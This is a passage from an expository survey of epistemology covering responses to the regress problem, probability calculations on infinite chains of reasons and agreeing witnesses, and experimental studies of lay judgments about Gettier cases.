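In 1980 he published a famous example to support this objection. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could have it. One day his clairvoyance gives him the true belief that the US President is in New York, which he has no other reason to hold. Most philosophers think it would be irrational for him to go on believing it, even though a reliable process produced it.

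Externalists have several replies:

- Goldman's extra condition, which he used against the crystal-ball gazer, also applies here. Norman could have reflected that people's sudden convictions about where the President is are rarely worth much, and this would have led him to drop the belief.
- William Alston required both reliability and a ground that the believer can be aware of, such as a visual experience. Nadia has such a ground and Norman does not.
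- Some externalists accept that Norman knows where the President is, but in a less impressive way than someone who also understands how they know.

Alston keeps what is attractive about externalism without counting Norman as justified, but he gives up the claim that reliability is enough for justification. BonJour could also change the example so that Norman has a vivid image of the President in New York.

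Externalism also seems to make it too easy to show that one's own faculties are reliable. Suppose Nadia looks at the table, believes that there is a cup on it, and notices that she seems to see a cup. She concludes that her eyes were right this time. She does this with a hundred other objects and concludes that her eyes are very reliable. If they are, she formed each belief about the objects reliably, and her reasoning from those beliefs looks fine too. But she hasn't checked her eyes against anything else, and someone with terrible eyesight who did the same would also conclude that their eyes were right every time.

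Richard Fumerton, whom Steup quotes, calls using perception to justify trust in perception "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity". *Epistemic Circularity*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers an account on which such an argument cannot help people who already doubt their eyesight. On this account, people who have never considered whether their eyesight is reliable could still use the argument to find out, which seems too easy. The article concludes that there seems to be no completely satisfactory solution.

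Pryor and Huemer face the same problem as externalists. They also let Nadia trust her eyes before she has any evidence that they are reliable, so they have to explain what is wrong with her hundred tests. But if she first had to establish that her eyes were reliable, she would have to use her memory or some other faculty, and its reliability would be in question too.

### Coherentism

Coherentists do not normally defend arguing in a circle. If Nadia says that there is a cup because she sees one, and that she must be seeing one because there is a cup, she has given no independent reason for either claim. Klein (2007), in *Human knowledge and the infinite progress of reasoning*, compares such reasoning to basketball players passing a ball around a circle. Each player gets the ball from the previous one, but this does not explain how the ball got into the circle.

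Bonjour later defended a different kind of coherentism in a 1985 book. On this view, justification belongs to a whole system of beliefs, and each belief is justified by being part of it. Nadia believes that she made tea five minutes ago, that she left it on the table, that the light is good and that she rarely mistakes other things for cups. Her belief about the cup fits well with these, and without it she would have to explain where her tea went. Because none of the beliefs has to be justified before the others, no belief has to be justified before itself.

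The isolation objection is that beliefs can fit together perfectly and have nothing to do with what the person experiences. Smithies quotes Ernest Sosa's example of a man who believes that he has a splitting headache and that there is a cubical piece of coal in front of him. He has no headache, and what he sees looks like a round, white snowball. If only the relations between his beliefs matter, he can make these beliefs justified by having enough others that fit with them, which is very hard to accept.

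The snowball example also counts against Donald Davidson's view that a person's only reasons for a belief are other beliefs. If experience could never be a reason for belief, the man's experience of a snowball could not count against his belief about the coal.

Bonjour tried to connect the system to the world by requiring it to treat some spontaneous beliefs as reliable, such as those people form when they look around. But the man might think his belief about the coal is one of these. Other coherentists allow experience to help justify beliefs, but only together with other justified beliefs. Smithies asks why experience can't justify beliefs alone if it can do so in combination. These coherentists can answer, as Sellars and Bonjour would, that an experience is evidence only for someone who has reason to trust it, but this brings back the dispute about the foundations.

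A related objection is that many incompatible systems are equally coherent. A good novel may be as coherent as a history book. Klein replies on the coherentists' behalf that justification depends on how a belief fits with a person's *actual* beliefs, so a novel does not justify anything for readers who know it is fiction. This answers the objection about novels, but the problem remains when people actually hold very different beliefs. Suppose Nadia's brother thinks that the table is always bare and that mirrors make cups appear on it. If his beliefs are as coherent as hers, coherence alone gives no reason to prefer hers.

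One can break the tie by giving perceptual beliefs a little justification of their own, which coherence with other beliefs then increases. Bonjour calls this weak foundationalism. Susan Haack defends a similar mixture and compares it to a crossword, where an answer has to fit both its clue and the answers that cross it. Experience is like the clues, and a person's other beliefs are like the crossing answers. This seems closer to how people check their beliefs than pure coherentism or a single chain of reasons. Weak foundationalism still has to explain how experience provides the initial justification, so Bonjour thought it faced the same basic objection as other kinds of foundationalism.

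Bonjour's demand also applies to coherentism. Klein, following Sosa, calls the holistic version "one-step foundationalism" because every belief is justified by a single feature, its membership in a coherent system. One can then ask why beliefs with this feature are likely to be true. If the answer is just another belief in the system, it seems no better than the foundationalist answers that coherentists reject. By the end of the 1990s, Bonjour had given up coherentism and become a foundationalist.

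### Infinitism

Infinitists think that justification requires an endless series of reasons. Until Peter Klein began to defend the view in the late 1990s, almost every philosopher who mentioned it rejected it, usually in a sentence or two. Klein bases it on two principles:

- **The principle of avoiding circularity:** a claim cannot be among its own reasons, or among the reasons for those reasons, however far back one goes.
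- **The principle of avoiding arbitrariness:** if a person has a justification for a claim, a reason for it is available to them, as well as a reason for that reason, and so on.

The first principle stops the reasons from repeating and the second stops them from running out, so together they require an endless series.

Most philosophers accept Klein's principle that a chain of reasons must not circle back on itself. He defends his other principle, that every reason needs a further reason, with an imaginary conversation. A foundationalist gives reasons for a belief until he reaches one he considers basic because it has some feature F. Someone asks whether beliefs with F are likely to be true. If the foundationalist says no, or that he doesn't know, he should not be relying on the belief. If he says yes, he has given a further reason for it, so the chain has not ended.

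Klein imagines a "Wednesday foundationalist", who treats every belief he forms on a Wednesday as basic, to show that it is reasonable to ask whether basic beliefs are likely to be true. Nobody holds this view, because nobody thinks that beliefs formed on Wednesdays are especially likely to be true. But answering Klein's question shows only that a foundationalist can give a further reason when asked. Steup points out that the belief did not necessarily depend on that reason before anyone asked.

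#### Finite minds

The oldest objection to infinitism is that people have finite minds. Nadia cannot go through infinitely many reasons before she concludes that there is a cup on the table, and she probably doesn't have infinitely many beliefs either.

Klein answers by distinguishing having reasons available from citing them. An endless series of reasons must be available to Nadia for the claim about the cup to be justified for her, but for her *belief* to be justified, she must have cited enough of them to satisfy the demands of the situation. Nobody ever cites them all, so no belief is completely justified. Klein accepts this because he does not think knowledge requires complete justification.

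Klein compares available reasons to money in a bank account, which people can have without knowing about it or withdrawing it. Suppose someone believes that Helena is the capital of Montana but has forgotten why. If they would look it up in an almanac when necessary, the almanac entry is a reason available to them. Engelsma's *Arbitrary Foundations?* gives another of Klein's examples. The fact that 366 + 71 = 437 can be available to people who have never thought about it, because they could do the sum.

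This is a reasonable answer to the objection that nobody can complete an infinite task, but it does not show that people have endless series of good reasons available. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* notes that infinitists have been asked for a convincing example and that one of the few available came from a critic. In Turri's *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism*, Fran sees that it is 2:05 and says that it is past 2:00. Her reason is that it is past 2:04, which she supports by saying that it is past 2:04:30, and she can keep halving the remaining time forever without repeating herself. But all of these reasons depend on her seeing that it is 2:05, so a foundationalist can accept the whole series.

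Steup tries to work out what a person like Nadia would say if the questions never stopped. She trusts her eyes because she remembers that they have been reliable, and she trusts her memory because she remembers that it has been reliable too. If someone asks again, she can only repeat this. He compares going on to testing the formula

1 + 2 + 3 + … + n = n²/2 + n/2

for one number after another when one already understands why it is true. There are infinitely many cases to test, but testing them adds nothing to one's understanding. If Steup is right, the conversation can continue forever, but it does not produce the endless supply of *new* reasons that Klein needs.

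#### Rival chains and the source of justification

A version of Burns's example of gods who vouch for one another can support any claim. One can support P with "Q, and if Q then P", support that with "R, and if R then both of those", and so on. Replacing "if Q then P" with "if Q then not P" supports the opposite claim in the same way.

Klein therefore requires each reason to meet some standard, such as making the next claim in the chain probable, and to be suitably connected with what the person already believes. In one of his examples, someone argues that all fish wear army boots because they have fins and everything with fins wears army boots. Klein does not count this as a reason. The restriction is sensible, but critics reply that whatever makes a chain of reasons good might also justify a belief when the chain is short.

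Carl Ginet, a foundationalist, objects that inference can pass on justification but cannot create it. If each reason in the chain is justified only if the next one is, it is unclear how any of them could be justified. Klein, in *Infinitism*, answers that giving a reason for a belief adds a new type of justification, which the reason itself need not have yet. Turri replies that if justification grows as people give more reasons, a foundationalist can increase it the same way, since a chain that eventually stops can also contain many reasons.

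Klein concedes to his opponents that people, dogs and even security devices can know things by detecting them reliably, without having any reasons. He requires endless reasons only for what he considers the most valuable kind of knowledge, which people get by examining their beliefs. So he does not have to deny that Nadia knows, in the ordinary sense, that there is a cup on the table. This makes infinitism more plausible, but Klein then relies on something like externalism to explain most everyday knowledge.

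### Default and hinge views

According to Michael Williams, the sceptic assumes that people must earn the right to a belief before holding it. Williams thinks justification works more like the presumption of innocence. People are entitled to many beliefs by default and have to defend them only when someone gives a specific reason for doubt.

If Nadia's optician tells her that she has an eye disease that causes hallucinations, she needs to check whether the cup is really there. If a stranger merely asks "But how do you know?" after everything she says, she does not have to keep answering. Williams holds that which beliefs need no defence depends on the situation, unlike a foundationalist, who claims that beliefs about what one sees are basic by nature.

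Apel's point that doubting one thing means taking others for granted comes partly from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein explored it in notes that he wrote shortly before his death in 1951 and that others published as *On Certainty*. He compared the things people hold fixed, such as their own names and the fact that they have never been on the moon, to the hinges on which a door turns. When Nadia wonders whether the object on the table is a cup or a small vase, she does not also wonder whether the table exists.

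Klein points out that these certainties can change. When Wittgenstein was writing, it was beyond question that a person had never been on the moon, but it is easy to imagine situations today in which someone would need evidence for this. Klein thinks foundationalists mistake a stopping place that is nearly always acceptable for one that always is. Williams can agree, since he never claimed that any belief was permanently safe from challenge.

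Crispin Wright tries to explain why it is rational to rely on such assumptions. To check her eyesight, Nadia would have to trust the sight test, the optician and her memory of the results. Every investigation takes some things for granted, and checking them would mean taking other things for granted. Wright argued in 2004 that a person has an "entitlement" to trust an assumption without evidence if there is no reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rely on assumptions that are no more secure.

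One objection is that an unavoidable assumption may still be false. Wright describes entitlement as a right to trust something, not as evidence that it is true. That right may be enough to show that Nadia isn't being irrational, but the sceptic can reply that it gives her no more reason than before to think there is a cup.

Another objection is that different people take different things for granted. Someone who grew up consulting an oracle might claim to be entitled to trust it. Williams has a good answer, because once critics point to the oracle's failed predictions, its followers have to defend their trust in it. But he has less to say about an oracle whose predictions nobody can check.

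### Being justified and justifying a belief

Alston distinguished between *being justified* in a belief, which is a state, and *justifying* the belief, which is something a person does, usually by giving reasons to someone else. A three-year-old who sees a cup can be justified in believing that it is there without being able to defend the belief to a philosopher.

Much of the trilemma's force comes from treating having a justified belief as the same thing as justifying it to someone. Agrippa's modes are moves in a debate, and Albert's rule is to look for justifications. If Nadia answers every "Why?", she will eventually repeat herself, stop or run out of time. She can therefore never finish justifying her belief to someone who won't stop asking, but it may still have been justified when she first looked at the table.

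Klein (2005), in *Infinitism's Take on Justification, Knowledge, Certainty and Skepticism*, compares the best kind of justified belief to earned income, because people get it only by working for it. A reliable belief that one has no reason to trust is like an inheritance one has not heard about. He imagines two people who believe that a woman called Dunnit committed a murder, because of her fingerprints, motive and opportunity. The first investigated carefully and can support each of these claims, while the second cannot say why he accepts them. Klein thinks that both are justified to some extent, but that only the first can go on to justify her belief fully.

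She is in a better position, and this explains why people value being able to give reasons. But the man's belief may have come from gossip or a grudge. If he had learned about the fingerprints from a reliable police report and then forgotten the source, it would be much less clear that his belief was defective. His inability to answer questions matters partly because it suggests that he never had good evidence.

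A question can also change what a person is justified in believing. If Nadia's optician gives her a serious reason to distrust her eyes and she has no answer, she can't defend her belief just by pointing out that it was justified before the appointment. A question with no reason behind it does not seem to have this effect. Engelsma quotes Leite's view that people may sometimes refuse to give further reasons, provided they have some. Leite considers it "sheer dogmatism" to refuse without having any.

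Distinguishing being justified from giving a justification does not defeat every version of the trilemma, because a sceptic can defend all of its premises without mentioning any conversation. It then doesn't matter how many questions Nadia can answer. The sceptic needs another reason to deny that seeing a cup can justify her in believing that it is there. Sellars's dilemma and Bonjour's demand are the main attempts to supply one, and both require more of Nadia than people normally require of someone who says there is a cup on the table.

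## What probability theory shows about endless chains and mutual support

Infinitists think an endless series of reasons can justify a belief, and coherentists think beliefs can justify one another. If a justified belief must at least be fairly probable, mathematics can settle some of the objections to both views. One objection to infinitism is that an endless chain leaves its conclusion with no definite probability, or a probability of zero. One objection to coherentism is that agreement between sources provides no support for a belief if none of the sources supports it alone.

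### Lewis and Reichenbach

In *Mind and the World Order* (1929), the American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that an endless chain of merely probable reasons reduces the probability of its conclusion to zero. Suppose a claim q is 90 per cent probable given A1, A1 is 90 per cent probable given A2, and so on. Lewis multiplied these probabilities together, which gives about 0.35 after ten links, 0.005 after fifty, and ever closer to zero after that. Some claims are obviously probable, so he concluded that every chain of reasons must end in something certain.

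The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach replied that Lewis had left out the possibility that q is true even if A1 is false. For example, someone may believe that the street is wet because it rained. Even if it didn't rain, a burst pipe may have made the street wet, so the probability that the street is wet has to include that possibility.

Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in a 1948 book, and admitted it within a month when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis, however, answered that Reichenbach still had to prove that an endless chain could lead to any probability other than zero, and doubted that he could. Reichenbach died in 1953, apparently without having tried.

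Other foundationalists have thought that an endless chain gives its conclusion no definite probability. If q is probable only given A1, and A1 only given A2, and so on, it seems that nobody can ever say how probable q is. In *Probabilistic Justification and the Regress Problem*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2008) reject both objections.

### Calculating the end of an endless chain

Let a be the probability of q if A1 is true, and b the probability of q if A1 is false. A1 supports q if a is greater than b. Since A1 must be either true or false,

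Pr(q) = a × Pr(A1) + b × (1 − Pr(A1)) = b + (a − b)Pr(A1).

The probability of A1 is still unknown. But if A2 supports A1 to the same degree, then Pr(A1) = b + (a − b)Pr(A2). Putting this into the first equation gives

Pr(q) = b + b(a − b) + (a − b)²Pr(A2).

After n steps, the result is

Pr(q) = b[1 + (a − b) + (a − b)² + … + (a − b)ⁿ⁻¹] + (a − b)ⁿPr(Aₙ).

Only the last term contains an unknown probability, and it gets smaller with every step as long as a − b is less than 1. In an endless chain it disappears, and the rest adds up to

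Pr(q) = b / (1 − a + b).

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2 at every link, the probability of q is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. This is a definite, nonzero number, so both objections fail.

*Epistemic Foundationalism and Aristotle's Principle of the Absolute* (2010) makes this less mysterious with an example. A bacterium has a certain mutation with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.02 if she did not. If the line began with a mutant 150 generations ago, the probability that a bacterium has the mutation today is 0.670. If the line had no beginning, the probability would be almost the same, at two thirds.

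With the figures 0.9 and 0.2, the probability settles at two thirds because gains and losses of the mutation balance there. When two thirds of the bacteria in a generation have the mutation, a tenth of their daughters, or one fifteenth of the next generation, lose it. A fifth of the other bacteria's daughters, also one fifteenth of the next generation, gain it. The proportion therefore stays the same, however the line began.

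### When Lewis is right

If b is zero, every term in the sum except the last disappears, leaving Pr(q) = aⁿPr(Aₙ). This is Lewis's product, and it does shrink to zero as n grows if a is less than 1. It would be the correct calculation for a mutation that bacteria can lose but can acquire only by inheritance.

If a is 1 and b is 0, each claim is true exactly when the next one is, so they all have the same probability. But the chain does not determine what that probability is. Those who thought an endless chain leaves its conclusion without a definite probability were right about this case, which is closest to a traditional chain of proofs.

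Real chains rarely have the same figures at every link. Frederik Herzberg objected that Atkinson and Peijnenburg had relied on examples of a special kind, and they replied in *The Solvability of Probabilistic Regresses* (2010). In general, the product of the differences a − b for all the links shows how much the far end of the chain matters. This product goes to zero unless the differences approach 1 very quickly. For example, if they are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the product never falls below one half, and the probability of q still depends on something infinitely far away. Such chains are exceptional, because their links have to become almost as strong as proofs in both directions.

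### Fading foundations

The calculation also applies to chains that stop. The table shows the probability of q when the last claim in the chain has probability 0 and when it has probability 1, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2.

| Number of links | Pr(q) if the last claim has probability 0 | Pr(q) if it has probability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
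| 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

After ten links, the last claim has a weight of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so making it certainly true rather than certainly false barely changes the probability of the first claim. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations".

Fading foundations make it less arbitrary to stop giving reasons. Someone who knows the figures for the first ten links can stop there, because nothing further back could change the probability of q by more than 0.03. This also helps with the objection that people have finite minds, since they need only a few links to estimate that probability closely.

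But the result helps infinitists less than it first appears to. If ten links are nearly as good as infinitely many, making the chain endless adds very little. Adding reasons can also make the conclusion less probable, as it does for q in the right-hand column of the table.

The formula also shows that all the probability in an endless chain comes from b, the chance that a claim is true even if the reason for it is false. The reasons affect how much of this chance carries over from one link to the next, but if b were zero, the resulting probability would be zero too. An infinitist therefore has to explain why claims have some chance of being true when the reasons for them are false.

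Two thirds may also be too low for justification. For the probability to reach 0.9, b has to be nine times 1 − a, as when a is 0.99 and b is 0.09. An endless chain can therefore make a claim very probable, but only for some values of a and b.

### Two witnesses and ten suspects

Reichenbach compared knowledge to an elastic net of probabilities floating in space. Lewis thought this was just a new kind of coherentism and replied that "unless some of them can stand up alone, they will all fall flat". But he thought agreement could make a claim much more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes his example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. If they were not telling the truth, their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence.

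Suppose that one of ten equally likely suspects committed a burglary. Each of two witnesses names the right person with probability 0.3. A witness who is wrong is equally likely to name any of the nine innocent suspects, so the probability that a witness names a particular innocent suspect is 0.7/9, or about 0.08. The witnesses have not spoken to each other, and neither is more likely to make a mistake because the other did.

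If one witness names Steve, the probability that he did it rises from 0.10 to 0.30. If both name him, it is about 0.62:

- They both name the right person with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
- They both name the same innocent person with probability 9 × (0.7/9)², or about 0.054.
- They therefore agree with probability of about 0.144, and are right in 0.09/0.144, or about 62 per cent, of these cases.

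Each witness is wrong more often than not, but when they agree they are probably right, because mistaken witnesses could give any of nine wrong names and would be unlikely to give the same one. A third witness of the same kind who also named Steve would raise the probability that they are right to about 0.86.

The witnesses have to be independent. If the second witness just repeats whatever the first one says, the probability stays at 0.30.

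The witnesses also have to be better than chance. If both guess at random, they both name the right person with probability 0.01 and the same innocent person with probability 0.09. The probability that Steve did it therefore stays at 0.10 after they both name him, as it would if a thousand random guessers named him. If each witness named the right person only 5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, their agreement would lower the probability to about 0.02.

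### Can agreement create justification?

Lewis held that each report needs at least a little credibility of its own. Bonjour disagreed in his 1985 book, arguing that Lewis's own example showed that independent witnesses need no initial credibility. If enough of them agreed, he thought, the only available explanation would be that they were telling the truth.

Michael Huemer argued against Bonjour in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Suppose that each of two independent reports, taken alone, leaves the probability of a claim unchanged. Each report is then equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Because the reports are independent, the probability of getting both is the product of their separate probabilities, which is also the same whether the claim is true or false. The two reports together therefore leave the claim's probability unchanged too.

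Bonjour's view may seem plausible because people are rarely certain that witnesses are guessing. If a thousand witnesses all identified Steve, one could reasonably suspect that some of them had seen something. But anyone who thinks this possible already gives the witnesses' reports a little credibility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies in defense of coherentism. Huemer now thinks that the proof uses the wrong definitions of independence and of having no initial credibility. Under his new definitions, agreement can raise a claim's probability, but he has not shown that it must.

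William Roche suggests that when Bonjour said a report had no credibility, he meant only that its content had a probability of 0.5 given the report, not that the report left the probability unchanged. Such a report can still be strong evidence, for example if it raises the probability that Steve did it from 0.1 to 0.5. If Roche's reading is right, Bonjour's claim is true but does not show that agreement can create justification from nothing.

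Ted Poston argues that the problem comes from using probability theory and that Paul Thagard's theory avoids it. Thagard's theory measures coherence mainly by how well claims explain one another. Coherentists can adopt it, but they then need another way to explain why coherent beliefs are likely to be true.

### Does more coherence mean more probable truth?

A novel can be as coherent as a history book, so a coherentist might claim only that more coherent sets of beliefs are more likely to be true, other things being equal.

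Testing this requires a measure of coherence. One measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Another, proposed by Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime. Two witnesses both say Steve did it, and two others both say it was Steve, Martin or David. The first measure gives both pairs a score of 1, because each pair agrees completely. Shogenji's measure gives the first pair 10 and the second about 3.3, because agreement on one suspect out of ten is more striking than agreement on three.

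Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a more coherent set of claims is not necessarily more likely to be true. The claims that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly do not fit together well. Adding that Tweety is a penguin makes the set more coherent but less likely to be true as a whole, since one more claim has to be true. But this argument ignores the evidence for the claims. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed that if a different person reports each claim, the three claims given all three reports can be more probable than the original two given only their own reports.

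In 2003, Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found a better argument, using two sets of three claims each from independent, equally reliable witnesses. The first set is more likely to be true when the witnesses are not very reliable, but the second is more likely to be true when they are more reliable. Coherence depends only on what the witnesses say, so it doesn't change with their reliability. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is therefore less likely to be true at some level of reliability.

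Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, proves a similar result for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. Each is either completely reliable or no better than chance, and nobody knows which. Let r be the probability that a witness is reliable, and h the probability of the claim before anyone speaks. A witness who is no better than chance asserts the claim with probability h. When both witnesses assert it, its probability becomes

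(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

In the burglary example, h is 0.1 for the claim that Steve did it and 0.3 for the claim that Steve, Martin or David did it.

| Probability that each witness is reliable | Both say it was Steve | Both say it was Steve, Martin or David |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Agreement on a specific claim is better evidence that the witnesses are reliable, because they are less likely to agree on it by chance. But a specific claim is also less probable to begin with, and which effect matters more depends on r. Shogenji's measure gives a higher coherence score to the witnesses who both name Steve, so it gets the first row wrong. A measure that ranked the pairs the other way would get the second row wrong. Olsson proves that any measure that gives different scores to different cases of full agreement fails in this way. The first measure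 avoids this only because it gives all such cases the same score, so it cannot help choose between them.

Critics can object that Olsson compares claims that were not equally probable initially. Bovens and Hartmann avoid this objection by comparing two sets of claims with the same initial probability. But Olsson points out that their result does not rule out a coherence measure that gives those two sets the same score. Bovens and Hartmann concluded that some sets cannot be compared for coherence, and proposed a way of ranking only the others.

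These results exclude a general rule, but coherence can still be a useful sign of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, by almost all established measures of coherence, a more coherent set is usually also more probable.

### Where the probabilities come from

All these calculations start from conditional probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.2 for a link in a chain or 0.3 for a witness. In the bacteria example, researchers can find the probabilities for a link by counting how many daughters of mutant and normal mothers have the mutation. One can judge a witness's reliability from past cases in which the truth is known from another source. A sceptic will ask what justifies trusting those counts and records.

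Without evidence for the figures, people can get almost any answer they like. In Burns's example, an endless chain of gods vouch for one another in support of P. A believer who uses 0.9 and 0.2 for every link concludes that P has a probability of two thirds. A doubter who uses 0.8 and 0.1 gets one third, and both calculations are correct.

*A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* accepts that infinitely many conditional probabilities could justify a claim, but considers this consistent with foundationalism, because the conditional probabilities could themselves be the foundation or rest on one. Atkinson and Peijnenburg see more of a conflict, and they have a point, because traditional foundations are beliefs that something is so, such as that there is a cup on the table, while a conditional probability is only how likely one thing is if another is true. But the trilemma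 applies to both kinds of belief, since one can ask for a reason to think that a probability is 0.9 or that there is a cup.

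## Laboratory experiments on lay judgments of Gettier cases

The usual argument against the JTB account depends on the judgment that Smith and people like him lack knowledge. Philosophers long assumed that almost anyone would agree. Since 2001, researchers have put Gettier cases to people with little or no philosophical training. The share of participants who attributed knowledge has ranged from zero in one experiment to more than four in five in some others.

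### The stolen watch and the worn coin

Starmans and Friedman (2012), in *The folk conception of knowledge*, pointed out that earlier experiments lacked matched controls. Without them, if most participants deny that a character knows something, researchers can't tell whether they are responding to the luck in the story or are sceptical about beliefs of that kind in general. Starmans and Friedman therefore wrote several versions of each story. They recruited American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks.

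In their first experiment, 144 people read about Peter, who leaves a book and his watch on the coffee table in his locked apartment and takes a shower. A burglar silently breaks in, takes the watch and leaves an identical one in its place. Participants chose whether Peter "really knows" or "only thinks" that there is a watch on the table, and 72 per cent chose "really knows". In the control, the question was about the book, which the burglar had not touched, and 88 per cent said Peter knew. When the burglar left a dollar bill in place of the watch, so that Peter's belief was false, only 11 per cent said he knew.

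A second story made the luck more obvious. One burglar takes Katie's blue pen, and another absent-mindedly leaves his own identical pen on the same table. Here 69 per cent said Katie knew there was a pen on the table, compared with 79 per cent in the control and 14 per cent when her belief was false.

These results would also fit the view that any true belief is knowledge, so Starmans and Friedman varied how good the character's reasons were. Jane, who owns a bookshop, puts a $20 bill in the cash register and goes to make coffee, and an employee swaps the bill for a newer one. When Jane had locked the register and been away for a few minutes, 70 per cent of participants said she knew that it contained a $20 bill, compared with 25 per cent when she had left it wide open for half an hour.

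In their last experiment, most participants did deny knowledge in one kind of Gettier case. Corey reads the date 1936 on an old quarter and puts it in his piggy bank. While he naps, his roommate shakes the coin out and takes it. Unknown to Corey, another 1936 quarter was already in the bank. In a second version, Corey's coin is really from 1938, but the date has partly rubbed off and he misreads it as 1936. Each of the 43 participants read one story of each kind, one about Corey and one about a tub of yogurt. They attributed knowledge 67 per cent of the time when the character had been right about the original object and 30 per cent when the character had been wrong. Counting only the first story each person read, the figures were 76 and 14 per cent.

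Starmans and Friedman call the real 1936 coin "authentic evidence" and the worn coin "apparent evidence", because the worn coin seems informative about the world but is not. Knowing a certain fact about apparent evidence would have stopped the person from forming the belief. Many of the philosophers' standard cases, including the stopped clock, involve apparent evidence. Starmans and Friedman therefore suggest that lay people deny knowledge in those cases because the evidence is bad, not because the belief is true by luck.

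This would still be a problem for the plain JTB account, since Corey's belief is justified and true in both versions. Starmans and Friedman accept that people may have a fourth requirement, that the evidence be authentic.

### A necklace, and a second chance to answer

*Lay Denial of Knowledge for Justified True Beliefs* (Nagel, San Juan and Mar, 2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its 208 participants, all Canadian undergraduates, each read a mixture of stories in random order. In one, Emma tries on a diamond necklace in a jewellery shop. A dishonest employee has replaced nearly all the diamonds in the tray with fakes that Emma could not tell from real ones, but hers happens to be real. In another, Luke believes that one of his co-workers has been on holiday in Las Vegas, because one of them, Victor, has shown him photographs of his trip. Victor faked the photographs, but another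 co-worker, Monica, secretly did go.

The students first answered the question "Does Emma know whether or not the stone is a diamond?" with yes, no or unclear. Those who said yes then chose whether Emma knows it is a diamond or feels like she knows but doesn't actually know. Nagel and colleagues added this second step because people sometimes use "know" loosely, as when someone says that John knew his team would win even though it lost.

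| Type of story | Denied knowledge at once | Denied it at the second step | Attributed it both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary true belief | 14% | 10% | 75% |
| True belief, with a possible error mentioned | 33% | 26% | 41% |
| Gettier case | 41% | 24% | 35% |
| Justified false belief | 68% | 18% | 14% |

The students also rated how justified each belief was on a scale from 1 to 7. Beliefs in Gettier cases averaged 6.1, close to the 6.5 for ordinary true beliefs. The students therefore thought the beliefs in Gettier cases were well justified, but in about two thirds of their answers they denied that they were knowledge.

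The second row of the table makes it less clear that luck was the reason. In those stories nothing is wrong with the shop, but the text mentions that Emma could not tell a diamond from a fake. That mention alone lowered steady attributions of knowledge from 75 to 41 per cent. The Gettier version contains the same sentence and the ordinary version doesn't, so the mention of fakes may explain much of the difference between them. Nagel and colleagues suggest that once readers start thinking about a possible mistake, they expect the character to guard against it too.

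Starmans and Friedman replied that the two-step question had biased the students towards denying knowledge. Only students who said yes answered again, so the second step could lower the rate of attribution but not raise it. At the first step, students attributed knowledge in 59 per cent of their yes-or-no answers about Gettier cases, close to the rate Starmans and Friedman had found.

Nagel, Mar and San Juan (2013), in *Authentic Gettier Cases*, answered that most of the students who reached the second step stuck with knowledge. This is weak evidence, because those students had just said that the character knew. A better argument is that, in the original figures, about 12 per cent of those who first said yes in the ordinary stories took it back, compared with 40 per cent in the Gettier cases. If the second question simply hinted that "yes" was the wrong answer, we would expect a similar effect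 in both. The question may still have had more influence on students who were already unsure.

The two teams also disagreed about authentic evidence. Nagel and colleagues had counted Emma's necklace as authentic evidence, since she sees a real diamond and forms no false belief about it. Starmans and Friedman objected that their own stories are different, because Peter knows that his watch is on the table before the burglar replaces it. Nagel and colleagues replied that if authentic evidence must be free of any hidden fact that would undermine the belief, having it is almost the same as having knowledge, so saying that people attribute knowledge when the evidence is authentic would explain very little. This criticism is fair for beliefs like Emma's, which participants judge at the moment she sees the stone. But the rule is informative in Peter's case, because it implies that he still knows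 after the burglar has replaced the watch.

They also pointed out that in both of Starmans and Friedman's main experiments, participants attributed knowledge somewhat less often in the Gettier case than in the control. The combined rates were 71 per cent and 84 per cent. Each experiment was too small to detect such a difference reliably, so the results do not show that the luck made no difference to anyone.

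### Telling the story in three stages

In *A conspicuous art* (2013), Turri argued that lay people overlook the structure of a Gettier case when they read it all at once. He put each stage on a separate screen. In the first, Robert displays a rare 1804 silver dollar in his library and goes to greet his dinner guests. In the second, a thief climbs through the window and steals it. In the third, participants learn that two centuries ago a carpenter dropped another 1804 silver dollar into the mortar of the library fireplace, where it will stay hidden forever. After each screen, participants answered whether there was an 1804 silver dollar in the library when Robert greeted his guests.

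Only 11 per cent said that Robert "really knows" there is an 1804 silver dollar in his library. The rest said he "only thinks he knows". In the control story, which also had three stages, Robert's coin just fell onto the rug, and 84 per cent said he knew. In another story, Zach sees a mule painted to look like a zebra in the lobby of an office building, while a company hides a real zebra elsewhere on the same floor. None of the 24 participants said he knew there was a zebra on that floor.

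The stories behind these figures differ from Peter's and Katie's in more than their layout. A coin sealed in a fireplace is a much stranger replacement than a pen on the same table. When Turri repeated Starmans and Friedman's version of Katie's story, 57 per cent of 28 participants attributed knowledge. In a three-stage version with two burglars, 44 per cent did. When Katie's husband, rather than a burglar, left the second pen, the figure fell to 24 per cent.

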